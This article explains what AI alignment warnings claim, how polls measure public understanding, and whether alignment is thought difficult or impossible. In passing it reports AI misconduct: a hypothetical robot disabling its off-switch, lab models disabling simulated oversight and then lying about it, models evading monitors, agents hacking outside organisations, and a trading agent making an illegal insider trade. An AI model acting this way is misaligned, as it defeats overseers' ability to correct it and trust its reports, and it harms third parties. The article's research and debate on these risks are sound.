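# Public misreadings of AI alignment claims and their consequences

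## What do people who warn about AI alignment actually claim?

AI alignment is the problem of making an artificial intelligence system pursue the goals its developers and users intend, and the research field that works on it. Misalignment is a system's failure to pursue those goals. The worry that people might lose control of intelligent machines is older than the technology. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, all founders of computing, each raised it, and Turing cited Samuel Butler's novel *Erehwon* (1872) in doing so, according to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026). Two episodes brought the subject to a wide public. In May 2023 leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence warning about extinction, and in September 2026 employees of the AI company Anthropic wrote online that the technology could kill everyone within a few years.

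Researchers who warn about AI alignment usually make conditional claims, saying that a certain outcome becomes likely if people build a certain kind of system in a certain way. Journalists, politicians and members of the public often come away believing something else, for instance that safe AI is impossible, doom is certain, robots will turn evil, or the warnings are a form of advertising. Readers need to know the original claims, including their conditions, to judge whether anyone has misunderstood them.

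### Superintelligence, existential risk, misuse and loss of control

Superintelligence means AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future, so the term also covers a future in which everyone survives under machines that nobody can correct. Usage varies, though. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people who speak of "doom" mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation. The bioethicist Nancy Jecker, in UW Medicine's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, uses "existential risk" more loosely, for activities that pose grave dangers to humanity, including climate change.

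The warnings cover two dangers that call for different remedies. Misuse is harm from people who deliberately use AI to hurt others, such as a criminal who has a chatbot write malicious code or a terrorist who gets its help with a pathogen. The AI in such a case does what its user wants. Loss of control is harm from an AI that acts on goals nobody intended and that people can no longer correct. Training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests helps against misuse and does little about a system whose own goals are wrong. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, file the two under separate headings, "malicious use" and "malfunctions". (Governments commissioned that assessment after their 2023 summit on AI safety, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it.)

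Definitions of loss of control differ slightly. Bengio and colleagues mean scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible, and they concentrate on systems that actively undermine control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also covers people passively ceding control. An irreversible loss of control does not always mean extinction. The possible outcomes in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* include dystopias and the complete marginalisation of humanity. Misuse and loss of control can also overlap, since someone might instruct an AI to escape human control, out of malice or from a belief that machines deserve fewer restrictions.

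### The argument, step by step

The fullest version of the argument comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers have studied the subject for two decades. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) ends with a demand for a worldwide halt, but the reasoning that leads up to the demand, which many people outside MIRI share in a weaker form, comes down to five claims:

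1. AI may come to exceed human ability at nearly every intellectual task.
2. Present training methods do not reliably give a system the goals its developers intend.
3. Very different goals lead a capable system to the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on and gaining resources.
4. A superintelligence that pursued those sub-goals against human interests could cause a catastrophe, up to extinction.
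5. Nobody yet has a method that is sure to prevent this.

MIRI's *The Problem* cites hardware and precedent as reasons to expect AI to exceed human ability. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Connecting ten times as many chips can give an AI ten times the computing power, whereas the width of the birth canal has limited the growth of the human brain. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. These arguments don't establish when AI will exceed human ability. The claim depends on developers continuing to build more general systems and on progress not stalling. Bengio and colleagues consider a slowdown before 2030, caused by bottlenecks in data or energy, one of several plausible outcomes.

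Experiments support the claim about training. Developers adjust the connections in a network until its outputs score well, rather than writing a modern AI system's behaviour line by line, so nobody designs its inner workings. The score may be a poor measure of what the developers want. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. A system may also learn the wrong lesson from a sound score. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. MIRI's researchers compare such failures to the human taste for sugar and fat, which evolved as a guide to nourishment and now leads people to junk food. The experiments show that such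 failures happen. The claim that a superintelligence would have badly wrong goals is an extrapolation from them, and it applies only to training that resembles today's.

Instrumental convergence is the argument that very different goals give an agent the same sub-goals. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates it in his lectures with a robot that must fetch the coffee. The robot cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead, so it must disable its off-switch. Suppose the robot scores 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it does not, and somebody may switch it off on the way with probability *p*. Its expected score is 1 − *p* if it leaves the switch alone, and 1 if it first disables the switch without penalty. Disabling the switch therefore scores higher for any *p* above zero, so a machine that picks the highest-scoring plan will do it. The calculation does not include fear, ill will or a wish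 to live. The result is the same for nearly any other errand, because a machine that has been switched off cannot complete it. Money, computing power and influence also help with most errands, so the reasoning extends to gaining resources.

Whether Russell's coffee-fetching robot disables its off switch depends on what its score counts. If the designers deduct a penalty *c* for touching the switch, disabling it yields 1 − *c*, and the robot leaves it alone whenever *c* is larger than *p*, the chance of being switched off. People who find the argument convincing can accept this and answer that a very capable planner would find routes nobody thought to penalise, such as locking the kitchen door on the person who might press the switch. MIRI's researchers similarly argue that developers, not being superhuman, cannot predict a superintelligence's strategies. Russell instead proposes a robot that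 aims to satisfy human preferences, is uncertain what they are, and treats human behaviour as evidence about them. Such a robot would take a hand reaching for the switch as a sign that it has got something wrong, and its best plan would be to let the person press it. Russell uses the coffee example to argue for this kind of design, which would defer to people and ask their permission.

The argument for instrumental convergence also assumes a system that pursues goals over long periods. A program that answers one question and stops would gain little from avoiding shutdown. MIRI's researchers think superintelligence would meet this condition, because companies want systems that finish long tasks, and finishing them requires persisting through obstacles. Bengio and colleagues mention research on systems that predict without acting, which might not meet the condition.

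The claim that wrong goals would lead to catastrophe needs a further argument. MIRI's researchers compare a misaligned superintelligence to Stockfish, a chess program that takes its opponent's pieces because captures help it win. Such a system could find other uses for the air, sunlight, water and food that people depend on, and people might threaten it by building a rival. Some optimists cite the economic principle of comparative advantage, under which even a party that is better at everything gains by trading with a weaker one. MIRI's researchers reply that the principle fails when the stronger party gains more by overpowering the weaker one than by trading with it, and they cite what happened to horses after the invention of the car. This reply shows that trade does not guarantee protection, but not that overpowering humanity would be easy. For that, they rely on a separate claim, that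 a superintelligence would be at least equal to a small nation of brilliant scientists working ten thousand times faster than people.

Bengio and colleagues write that the catastrophe would require AI systems to have sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives them the opportunity. A customer-service chatbot, for example, lacks opportunities that a system with access to cloud computing has.

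MIRI and the international experts come closest to agreeing on the lack of a sure method for aligning AI. Bengio and colleagues describe alignment as "an open scientific problem". They report that early attempts to reduce behaviours that evade oversight have not eliminated them, and that penalising such behaviour can lead a model to produce outputs that evade the monitor. The AI company OpenAI wrote in 2023, in a passage quoted by MIRI, that "our current alignment techniques will not scale to superintelligence". MIRI's researchers add that ordinary trial and error will not work, because a single failure with a superintelligence could leave no chance to try again. These claims are about present knowledge and do not rule out finding a method, though the people making them differ over how likely that is.

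### How strongly three well-known texts put it

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement signed by Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and by the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, among others. It called for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear ...". DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported that this was the whole statement, under a preamble more than twice as long that was intended to "open up discussion". The sentence gives no probability, date or mechanism, and does not mention alignment. When the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, listed pathways to such risks for reporters, he included bioweapons, which are a risk of misuse rather than misalignment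 (Bova, 2023, *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI’s Threat to Humanity*). The signatories endorsed a claim about priorities, but the headline of the Center's own *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further and put the risk itself "on Scale with Nuclear War".

MIRI makes a far stronger claim. Its researchers predict extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with "anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods", and its leadership gives that outcome more than a 90 per cent chance unless governments step in aggressively. The researchers also write, without qualification, "If anyone builds ASI, everyone dies" (ASI is artificial superintelligence), but a few lines later they limit the point to a technical backdrop "at all like the current one". They expect that there are ways in principle to build AI without the defects they describe,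 and regard this as a long-term hope. The halt they propose would last until people can make superintelligence alignable.

The *International AI Safety Report* is the most cautious of the three. It describes loss-of-control scenarios as hypothesised, notes that some experts consider them implausible while others give credence to outcomes as severe as extinction, and makes no policy recommendations. It cites limited laboratory findings, in which models that researchers had told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then gave false accounts of what they had done. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, but their evidence was from before December 2025. They could not take into account that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their AI agents had hacked into outside organisations.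 Bengio signed the 2023 sentence and also chairs the report, which carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent his views, so the claims readers attribute to him depend on which text they have read.

### Which steps informed critics reject

Many well-informed people know this argument and reject part of it. In UW News' *Q&A* (2026), five University of Washington researchers answered a question about the summer's hacks. Noah A. Smith, a computer scientist, granted that the episodes may establish an important new capability, but did not think they establish "the broader risk people are inferring", because that depends on the access, permissions and safeguards the system had. Bengio and colleagues set out the same condition about deployment, and Smith concluded that nobody had yet shown it to hold. Franziska Roesner found the hacks somewhat alarming, but blamed people who run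 complex, interconnected systems without standard safeguards and auditing, and set aside the idea of a runaway AI as hypothetical. The legal scholar Ryan Calo was sceptical about the companies' timing but still called the behaviour concerning. Chirag Shah partly agreed with critics who accuse the big labs of scaremongering to distract from present harms, but he also agreed with Hinton about security threats and feared that people might have no time to reverse the damage.

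Others reject different steps of the argument. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, denies that Anthropic and OpenAI can create superintelligence. The writer of the blog Bayesian Investor agrees that AI will not stop at the human level and that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal, but disagrees with MIRI about how hard adequate alignment is. He therefore places most of his hope in strategies that don't require a halt to AI development. A commenter on a LessWrong copy of *The Problem* thinks the risk is serious but objects that MIRI's case depends on a very fast jump from near-human to superhuman AI. If researchers had three years to work with near-human systems first, the commenter argues, it would be much harder to say whether an AI takeover is likely.

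*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) raises a more systematic doubt, judging the scenarios to have "weak plausibility". It takes this finding as a reason to keep monitoring the capabilities that would enable a loss of control and to continue research on it, not as a reason for governments to drop the subject.

### Telling a misreading from a disagreement

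None of this is misreading. The Bayesian Investor post, for instance, quotes MIRI's points word for word before explaining where its writer disagrees. A misreading attributes to a claim something that its authors never said or that they expressly deny, and it is a misreading whether or not the claim is true. Someone who thinks MIRI exaggerates the difficulty of alignment disagrees with MIRI, but someone who reports that MIRI considers safe superintelligence impossible misreads it. Citing the *International AI Safety Report* for the view that extinction is likely is also a misreading.

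The wording of a warning is sometimes part of the reason people misread it. MIRI's sentence "If anyone builds ASI, everyone dies" mentions no condition about methods, so a reader who sees only that sentence may not realize that the full document includes one. Other misreadings depend on how a reader interprets a phrase. The journalist who introduced the five Washington researchers in UW News called the warnings "Terminator-esque claims". That is a reasonable description of the scale of the predicted disaster, but some readers may take it to mean that the machines will hate people. MIRI's researchers expressly deny this, writing that the outcome would require no malice or resentment on the part of the AI.

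## What do surveys show the public believes about AI risk?

Most Americans now tell pollsters that AI might threaten humanity. Polls are good evidence of how many people worry but much weaker evidence of what people understand, because pollsters usually ask how people feel about AI and seldom ask what they think researchers' warnings mean.

### Two polls from September 2026

Seventy-three per cent of American adults are concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Thirty-eight per cent were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned, while 14 per cent were not so concerned and 11 per cent not concerned at all. The poll surveyed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September and had a margin of error of plus or minus 3.5 percentage points, according to Claims Journal's *AI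 Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). Quinnipiac polls by telephone, and for a July survey its live interviewers called random landline and mobile numbers and spoke English or Spanish (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026).

Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Fifty-two per cent chose the humans and 33 per cent the agents. Another 2 per cent volunteered that neither would harm humanity, and 12 per cent had no opinion. The two answers correspond only roughly to misuse and loss of control, because a trading program that crashed a market by itself would count as an autonomous agent doing harm even if its owners could switch it off and repair it.

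Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, concluded that Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to do harm. The survey question doesn't quite support his conclusion, because it made respondents choose between that danger and AI acting by itself. The 33 per cent who chose AI acting by itself don't include people who worry about both but chose misuse, so the share who worry about AI acting by itself is probably much larger. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026), published less than two weeks before Quinnipiac's release, found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

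The London firm Public First polled 2,064 adults online for the news outlet Politico from 13 to 15 September, with a margin of error of 2.2 points, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Asked to rate the risk that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity, 17 per cent called it "almost certain", 20 per cent "significant" and 26 per cent "moderate". Another 15 per cent saw a small risk and 7 per cent saw none, according to *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Together, those two figures match the 22 per cent that *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports for "a very small to no risk".

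This one question can produce several accurate headline figures, depending on which answers are counted. Of the respondents, 78 per cent saw at least some risk, 63 per cent rated it "moderate" or higher, and 37 per cent rated it "significant" or higher. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) uses the second figure. The answers don't support the word "terrified" in the headline of Landymore's article, because respondents rated the size of a risk, and a person can call a risk moderate without being frightened of it.

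Even the top answer, "almost certain," is hard to interpret. A respondent who picked it may have meant that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, or only that there is almost certainly some risk of this. The first view is about as strong as the prediction by MIRI's leadership, but without MIRI's conditions. Many cautious people hold the second view.

### Has the public become more worried?

Most older polls asked different questions from recent ones, so they are a poor baseline. In October 2025, a Yahoo/YouGov poll found that most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day, according to Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things*. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported that only 27 per cent of 3,008 registered voters surveyed between 29 May and 3 June 2026 thought human extinction because of AI was likely. By mid-September, 63 per cent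 of Public First's respondents saw at least a moderate risk. If these figures formed one series, fear would have fallen by about half between the first two polls and more than doubled by the third. The hacks by AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer may account for some of the rise, but differences between the questions and the samples are a much likelier explanation for both changes.

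Polls that repeat the same question show the trend better, and their results are mixed. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern about this rose among liberals from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in September 2026, but stayed level among conservatives. The share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives was 53 per cent in September, hardly changed since March despite the hacks in between.

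The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that wants more public attention to the subject, has run the longest-running attempt to measure awareness without prompting. Since December 2022 it has asked Americans to list three events "that you believe could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years". It counts a person as aware if the list includes AI, robots or computers, but not if it only mentions "technology". Seven per cent qualified in December 2022, 12 per cent in April 2023, 15 per cent in April 2024 and 24 per cent in the latest round. The Observatory recruits about 300 people through Prolific, a website that pays study participants. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of nearly five points, but the rise from 7 to 24 per cent is well outside it.

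The Observatory's writer calls the method rough and does not think the 24 per cent means much by itself. Some respondents did not take the questions seriously, and some contradicted themselves. One reader objected that people may know the warnings about AI well and consider three other catastrophes likelier. The writer accepts the point but doubts that it changes the result much, since few people have three other extinction worries. He also observes that when the Observatory asked people directly for a probability of extinction, many gave a number, sometimes a high one, even if they did not see AI as an existential risk. This is relevant to every poll about the size of the risk.

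### How questions shape the answers

Two polls from the spring of 2026 show how much the answer format matters. In March, 80 per cent of the 1,397 adults in a Quinnipiac poll were very or somewhat concerned about AI, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026). Between 31 March and 2 April, YouGov (2026) gave 1,099 adult citizens a list of feelings about advances in AI and asked them to tick all that applied. Forty-seven per cent ticked "concerned" and 54 per cent ticked "cautious". A scale from "very" to "not at all" makes everyone rate their concern, and a mildly uneasy person will usually choose "somewhat". Given a list, the same person can tick "cautious" and leave "concerned" blank.

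Neither figure shows what people are concerned about. In the same March poll, 70 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), and someone worried only about unemployment would have answered "very concerned" as readily as someone worried about extinction. Travis M., writing for the website Clearer Thinking, described a study of Americans' worries about AI that used data from October 2025 and separated 16 concerns.

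The choice of possible answers also affects poll results. Nearly four in ten adults told Gallup and Bentley University that AI does more harm than good, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*, compared with Quinnipiac's 53 per cent. Gallup (2026) described this as a cooling after two years of improving attitudes, so both polls suggest a poor mood, though their figures differ by about 13 points. Quinnipiac reported only two substantive answers, more harm and more good, whereas a question that also offers "about the same" draws people away from both. Quinnipiac also asked about people's own day-to-day lives, which people can answer differently from a question about society.

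In September 2025 the advocacy group Demand Progress commissioned an online poll of 2,000 adults (*2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults*, 2025). When asked whether AI could soon "be used in ways that are dangerous", 63 per cent said yes, 17 per cent said no and 20 per cent were unsure. Respondents could say yes without thinking such uses were likely. The question gave the examples of developing biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or blackmailing users. A yes could therefore refer to misuse, such as a terrorist developing a weapon with AI's help, or to something the AI would do itself, which is what blackmailing users sounds like. The examples also bring up dangers that many respondents might not have thought of.

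Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads to them, particularly if they have no firm opinion. Survey researchers call this acquiescence. It is a reason to treat agree-or-disagree questions with caution, but their results can still be useful. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that 69.5 per cent of respondents at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology will have unintended harmful outcomes, and 51.7 per cent agreed that it will have unintended valuable ones. At least 21 per cent must have agreed with both, which is consistent because a technology can have both kinds of outcome. Opposing statements are a better test of acquiescence, and the respondents look fairly careful on these. While 45.4 per cent agreed that AI will make life better for the average person, 34.9 per cent agreed that it will make life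 worse. Those shares add up to 80 per cent, so it is possible that nobody agreed with both.

The best-known agree-or-disagree result about extinction from AI comes from a 2023 survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. It asked Americans about the Center for AI Safety's statement that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Fifty-nine per cent agreed and 26 per cent disagreed, according to Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*. Nobody checked how much of that agreement came from acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever statement is presented. Pollsters could measure this by giving half of the sample the opposite statement. If far fewer than 59 per cent rejected it, part of the support for the original would be politeness.

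Surveys also give very different numbers when people rate a danger than when they rank it against other issues. In Jain's survey, 27 per cent of voters thought extinction from AI likely, but 6 per cent put AI among their top two issues. Among all voters, 25 per cent thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two. AI has low salience for these voters, meaning that they consider it less important than other issues. Jain's title describes them as people who "don't care", but the question can't show that. A voter who lists housing and health care may care about AI as a third issue, or may think that no politician can do anything about it.

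### What people think a chatbot does

A few surveys have tested knowledge instead of opinion. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research questioned 2,301 American adults, with a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points, and published the full dataset. The education researcher Punya Mishra analysed it in *How do people think AI works?* (2026) and found that 86 per cent knew that chatbots write text and answer questions. Only 28 per cent chose the correct description of how a chatbot answers, which is that it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. Forty-five per cent thought that it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21 per cent that it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6 per cent that a human in the background writes the reply.

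Using chatbots did not help. Among regular users, 27 per cent chose the correct answer and 44 per cent chose the database. There were four options, so random guessing would have scored 25 per cent. Many of those who chose the database probably had no idea how chatbots work before they saw the options, and most computer systems people use at work do contain a database. The answer is also not always wrong, since many chatbots now search the web before they answer. The 45 per cent figure is therefore better evidence of a lack of knowledge than of a settled false belief.

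When asked how AI learns to write, 39 per cent of respondents correctly chose that it reads huge amounts of text, while 33 per cent chose that programmers wrote down the rules and 23 per cent that people typed in answers to millions of questions. These mistakes matter more for alignment, because the worry about misalignment begins with the fact that nobody writes a modern system's behaviour by hand. People who think programmers wrote the rules will naturally conclude that programmers can rewrite them, and that a machine with bad goals would be the work of a bad or careless programmer. Those who think people typed in the answers are picturing a system that only looks up stored text, which would have no goals that training could get wrong.

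These figures do not establish why people reject the warnings. Mishra reports no link between knowledge and views on extinction, and a person who knows that chatbots predict words may find it just as hard to see how predicting words could kill anyone. Mishra's own concern is that people who imagine a database will trust false answers. Only 51 per cent understood that these systems make things up, with non-users slightly ahead of users (52 to 49 per cent).

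The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, tested beliefs closer to the warnings. It found that just under half of adults could accurately assess AI's ability to deceive humans, and fewer could accurately assess its ability to act to avoid being shut down. The institute sorted people by score into high, moderate and low knowledge groups, with about three in five in the moderate group. Those in the high group were more likely to regard the risks as a good reason not to develop expert-level or superhuman AI. This is a correlation, reported by an organisation that hopes people will reach that conclusion. The scoring is also debatable, because the evidence that AI resists shutdown comes largely from laboratory tests, and someone who thinks those tests prove little could lose a point for a disagreement rather than an error.

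### Why some people rejected the extinction sentence

Multiple-choice questions can suggest answers that respondents would not have thought of themselves. Rethink Priorities avoided this by following up its 2023 poll with an open question. It recruited 1,101 American adults through Prolific, asked whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement, and had them explain why in their own words. One researcher sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed into themes, and another checked the sorting. A comment could belong to several themes, so the shares do not add up to 100%.

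| Reason given | Share of the 342 | Is it a misreading of the sentence? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other priorities matter more | 36.0% | Usually a disagreement; a misreading if the person took "alongside" to mean "as bad as" |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | Disagreement |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | Disagreement about urgency; the sentence gives no date |
| Humans will keep AI under control | 8.8% | Disagreement, often resting on a mistaken idea of how AI works |
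| AI brings benefits | 8.8% | Disagreement, or compatible with the sentence |
| AI is not capable of it, for instance because it has no feelings | 5.0% | Often a misreading; the sentence does not mention feelings |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | A view about where the fear comes from |
| AI has no body | 0.6% (two people) | Mistaken assumption about what the danger requires |

The most common reason, given by just over a third of these people, was that other problems, such as climate change, war or disease, deserved more attention. Younger respondents gave this reason more often than older ones (43 versus 28 per cent). Several people objected to comparing AI with nuclear war at all. Rethink Priorities points out that readers can take the comparison to mean that AI is exactly as important as nuclear war, that it belongs in roughly the same class, or only that governments should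 include it in their list of dangers. The strongest reading is understandable, since the Center's own press release had put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War".

The comments about control show the clearest misunderstandings of the technology. One respondent wrote that AI "will only do as programed". Another argued that companies can control exactly what AI does because they have managed to filter out illegal and sexual content. Such filters guard against misuse, but they do not show that the system's own goals are right.

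The control, capability and no-body themes together account for at most 14.4 per cent of those who disagreed, or between 4 and 5 per cent of everyone Rethink Priorities recruited. That is much lower than the third of Americans who told Searchlight that programmers wrote the rules. The two figures are compatible because a list of options would overcount a misconception, while an open question will undercount it, since people volunteer the one or two reasons that come to mind and leave out the assumptions behind them.

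Rethink Priorities also cautions that people may not know the real reasons for their opinions and may invent respectable ones when asked. It adds that the sample was small and not nationally representative, with a median age of 30 among those who disagreed. The study is also more than three years old, and "AI is not a threat yet" was easier to write in 2023, when one respondent cited Siri's inability to reliably take down a text message.

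The biggest gap is that Rethink Priorities did not sort the comments of people who agreed with the sentence. Many of them merely repeated that AI is risky, and some may have been imagining hateful robots. A misreading can lead someone to agree as easily as to disagree, and a study of only the people who disagreed would miss the first kind.

### Which misreadings have pollsters measured?

Pollsters have directly measured misconceptions about AI systems, such as the beliefs that they look up answers in a database or follow rules written by programmers. Rethink Priorities has also counted how often people who disagreed with one statement raised certain objections unprompted. These results concern mistakes about machines. To find out whether people misread researchers, a pollster has to ask what they think researchers claim, and neither Quinnipiac nor Public First did. Public First came closest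 when it asked whether AI leaders mean their warnings. About half of the respondents thought that they do, and 26 per cent thought that the warnings are marketing. The question measured beliefs about the leaders' motives, but not what people think the leaders are warning about.

The evidence that people hear "safe AI is impossible" or "doom is certain" comes from headlines, speeches and online arguments, where a writer attributes the claim to somebody and a reader can check it against the original. This commentary shows that the misreading exists, but not how many people share it. That number can't be estimated from the 17 per cent who answered "almost certain" either. Some of them may have read MIRI's case and accepted it, others may have heard "there is a chance" as "it will happen", and a few may have expected the end of the world anyway.

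Surveys also don't show whether people believe that AI must turn evil to be dangerous. People who told CBS News that they worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people may picture a machine that hates them, or one that harms them while pursuing some other goal. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten adults want the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority, but people could want this whichever machine they picture. A pollster could easily distinguish the two views by showing people a researcher's actual warning and asking which of several statements it makes.

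## Does "difficult" mean "impossible"?

People who warn about AI alignment broadly agree that nobody yet has a reliable way to align a superintelligence. They disagree about whether anyone will find one. Popular accounts often merge four different claims:

1. Aligning a superintelligence is impossible in principle, however long researchers work on it.
2. It is impossible with current techniques, so somebody would have to invent better ones.
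3. It is possible, but researchers are unlikely to manage it before somebody builds a superintelligence.
4. It is difficult, but researchers are on track to manage it in time.

These claims call for different responses. If alignment is impossible in principle, the only safe course is never to build a superintelligence. If only current techniques fail, a temporary halt might be enough, because research could continue in the meantime. If researchers are on track, a halt might delay useful technology for little gain in safety. Some of the claims are also compatible, since someone convinced that current techniques will fail may still expect good replacements within a few years.

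### Who makes which claim

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, is a prominent defender of the claim that alignment is impossible in principle. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he concluded that the best anyone can hope for is "Safer AI", never AI that is 100 per cent safe. He was writing about the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He accepts that a program that only plays noughts and crosses is fully controllable, because people can verify its source code. He also accepts that partial control of other systems may sometimes be possible, but considers it inadequate because where extinction is at stake "there is no such thing as partial safety".

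In September 2026 Yampolskiy told the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that AI developers are trying to build a "perpetual safety machine", which would have to work for ever without a single mistake, however capable the AI became and whoever attacked it. Asked about his widely quoted 99 per cent chance of extinction, he said the number represents the impossibility of building a controlled superintelligence, just as anyone would give zero odds of building a perpetual motion machine. He wants a permanent ban on general superintelligence but does not object to narrow systems that do one job superhumanly well, such as predicting how proteins fold. Later in the interview he said he doubted anyone would get a friendly superintelligence "with methods we're currently using". That is a much weaker claim than impossibility, and a listener could easily miss the change.

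Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, sounds just as bleak, but he denies that alignment is impossible in principle. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* he writes that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He expects the solutions in that textbook to be simple, and compares them to an advance in neural networks. For decades, most networks used a complicated function at each artificial neuron, which worked badly in networks with many layers. Researchers then found that a trivial function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, worked much better. Yudkowsky thinks alignment researchers are still using complicated methods and have not yet found the simple ones.

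His pessimism comes from both a shortage of time and MIRI's argument that developers get only one try. Within about two years of the first developer building a system able to kill everyone, he expects five others to be able to build one too. He says ordinary human science would overcome every difficulty he lists if it had a century and unlimited retries.

Yudkowsky's standard of success is also very low. He would accept a powerful AI that carried out one vital engineering task with less than an even chance of killing more than a billion people. So even if Yampolskiy is right that perfect safety is unattainable, alignment as Yudkowsky defines it could still be achievable. The two men also use the word "impossible" differently. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky distinguishes a mathematical proof of impossibility from "I can't see any way to do that" and says he had only ever meant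 the latter, whereas Yampolskiy is trying to prove impossibility.

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares later wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its title, like the similar sentence in MIRI's *The Problem*, leaves out the condition about current methods, but the book's thesis, which Lawfare quotes in full, includes it. Soares began his answer with the same condition when the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked him whether superhuman AI would kill us all.

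Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, is less certain than either. In September 2026 he wrote that the company does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and is "not clearly on track to". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* quoted him accurately but then reported that his employer "is not on a path to finding one". Hubinger's wording allows that Anthropic may be on track and can't yet tell, which the paraphrase rules out. The article is otherwise careful and stresses that his estimate of the odds of extinction is personal. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, kept the qualifier, as did The Rundown AI's newsletter item *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*, which added that Hubinger considers today's models low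 risk. Nolan also quotes Hubinger's colleague Samuel Marks, who says that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

Some people do expect alignment to succeed. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* takes that view and discusses a well-known test in which a ChatGPT-powered agent traded shares for a firm. One simulated colleague flagged the risk of insider trading but passed on news of a coming merger, another said that everyone was counting on the agent, and the agent bought 2,000 shares. The article argues that the model inferred its users wanted the illegal trade. If so, it was following the wrong people's wishes rather than pursuing a goal of its own, which is less frightening. It is still misalignment if the developers intended the agent to obey the law.

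Optimists tend to dispute Yudkowsky's premise that developers get only one try. They expect developers to fail many times with weaker systems and learn from each failure, as engineers learned from collapsed bridges. Yudkowsky answers that some problems will appear only once a system is dangerous, because a weaker system has no real opportunity to deceive or overpower anyone.

Between these positions are people who see progress but doubt that it is fast enough. According to Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), more capable models have also been better aligned on several measures, but the improvement has not kept up with the higher stakes. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, similarly wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring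 well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. In his view, whether developers are "on track" depends on how fast they make AI more capable, so slowing down could put them on track without any new discovery.

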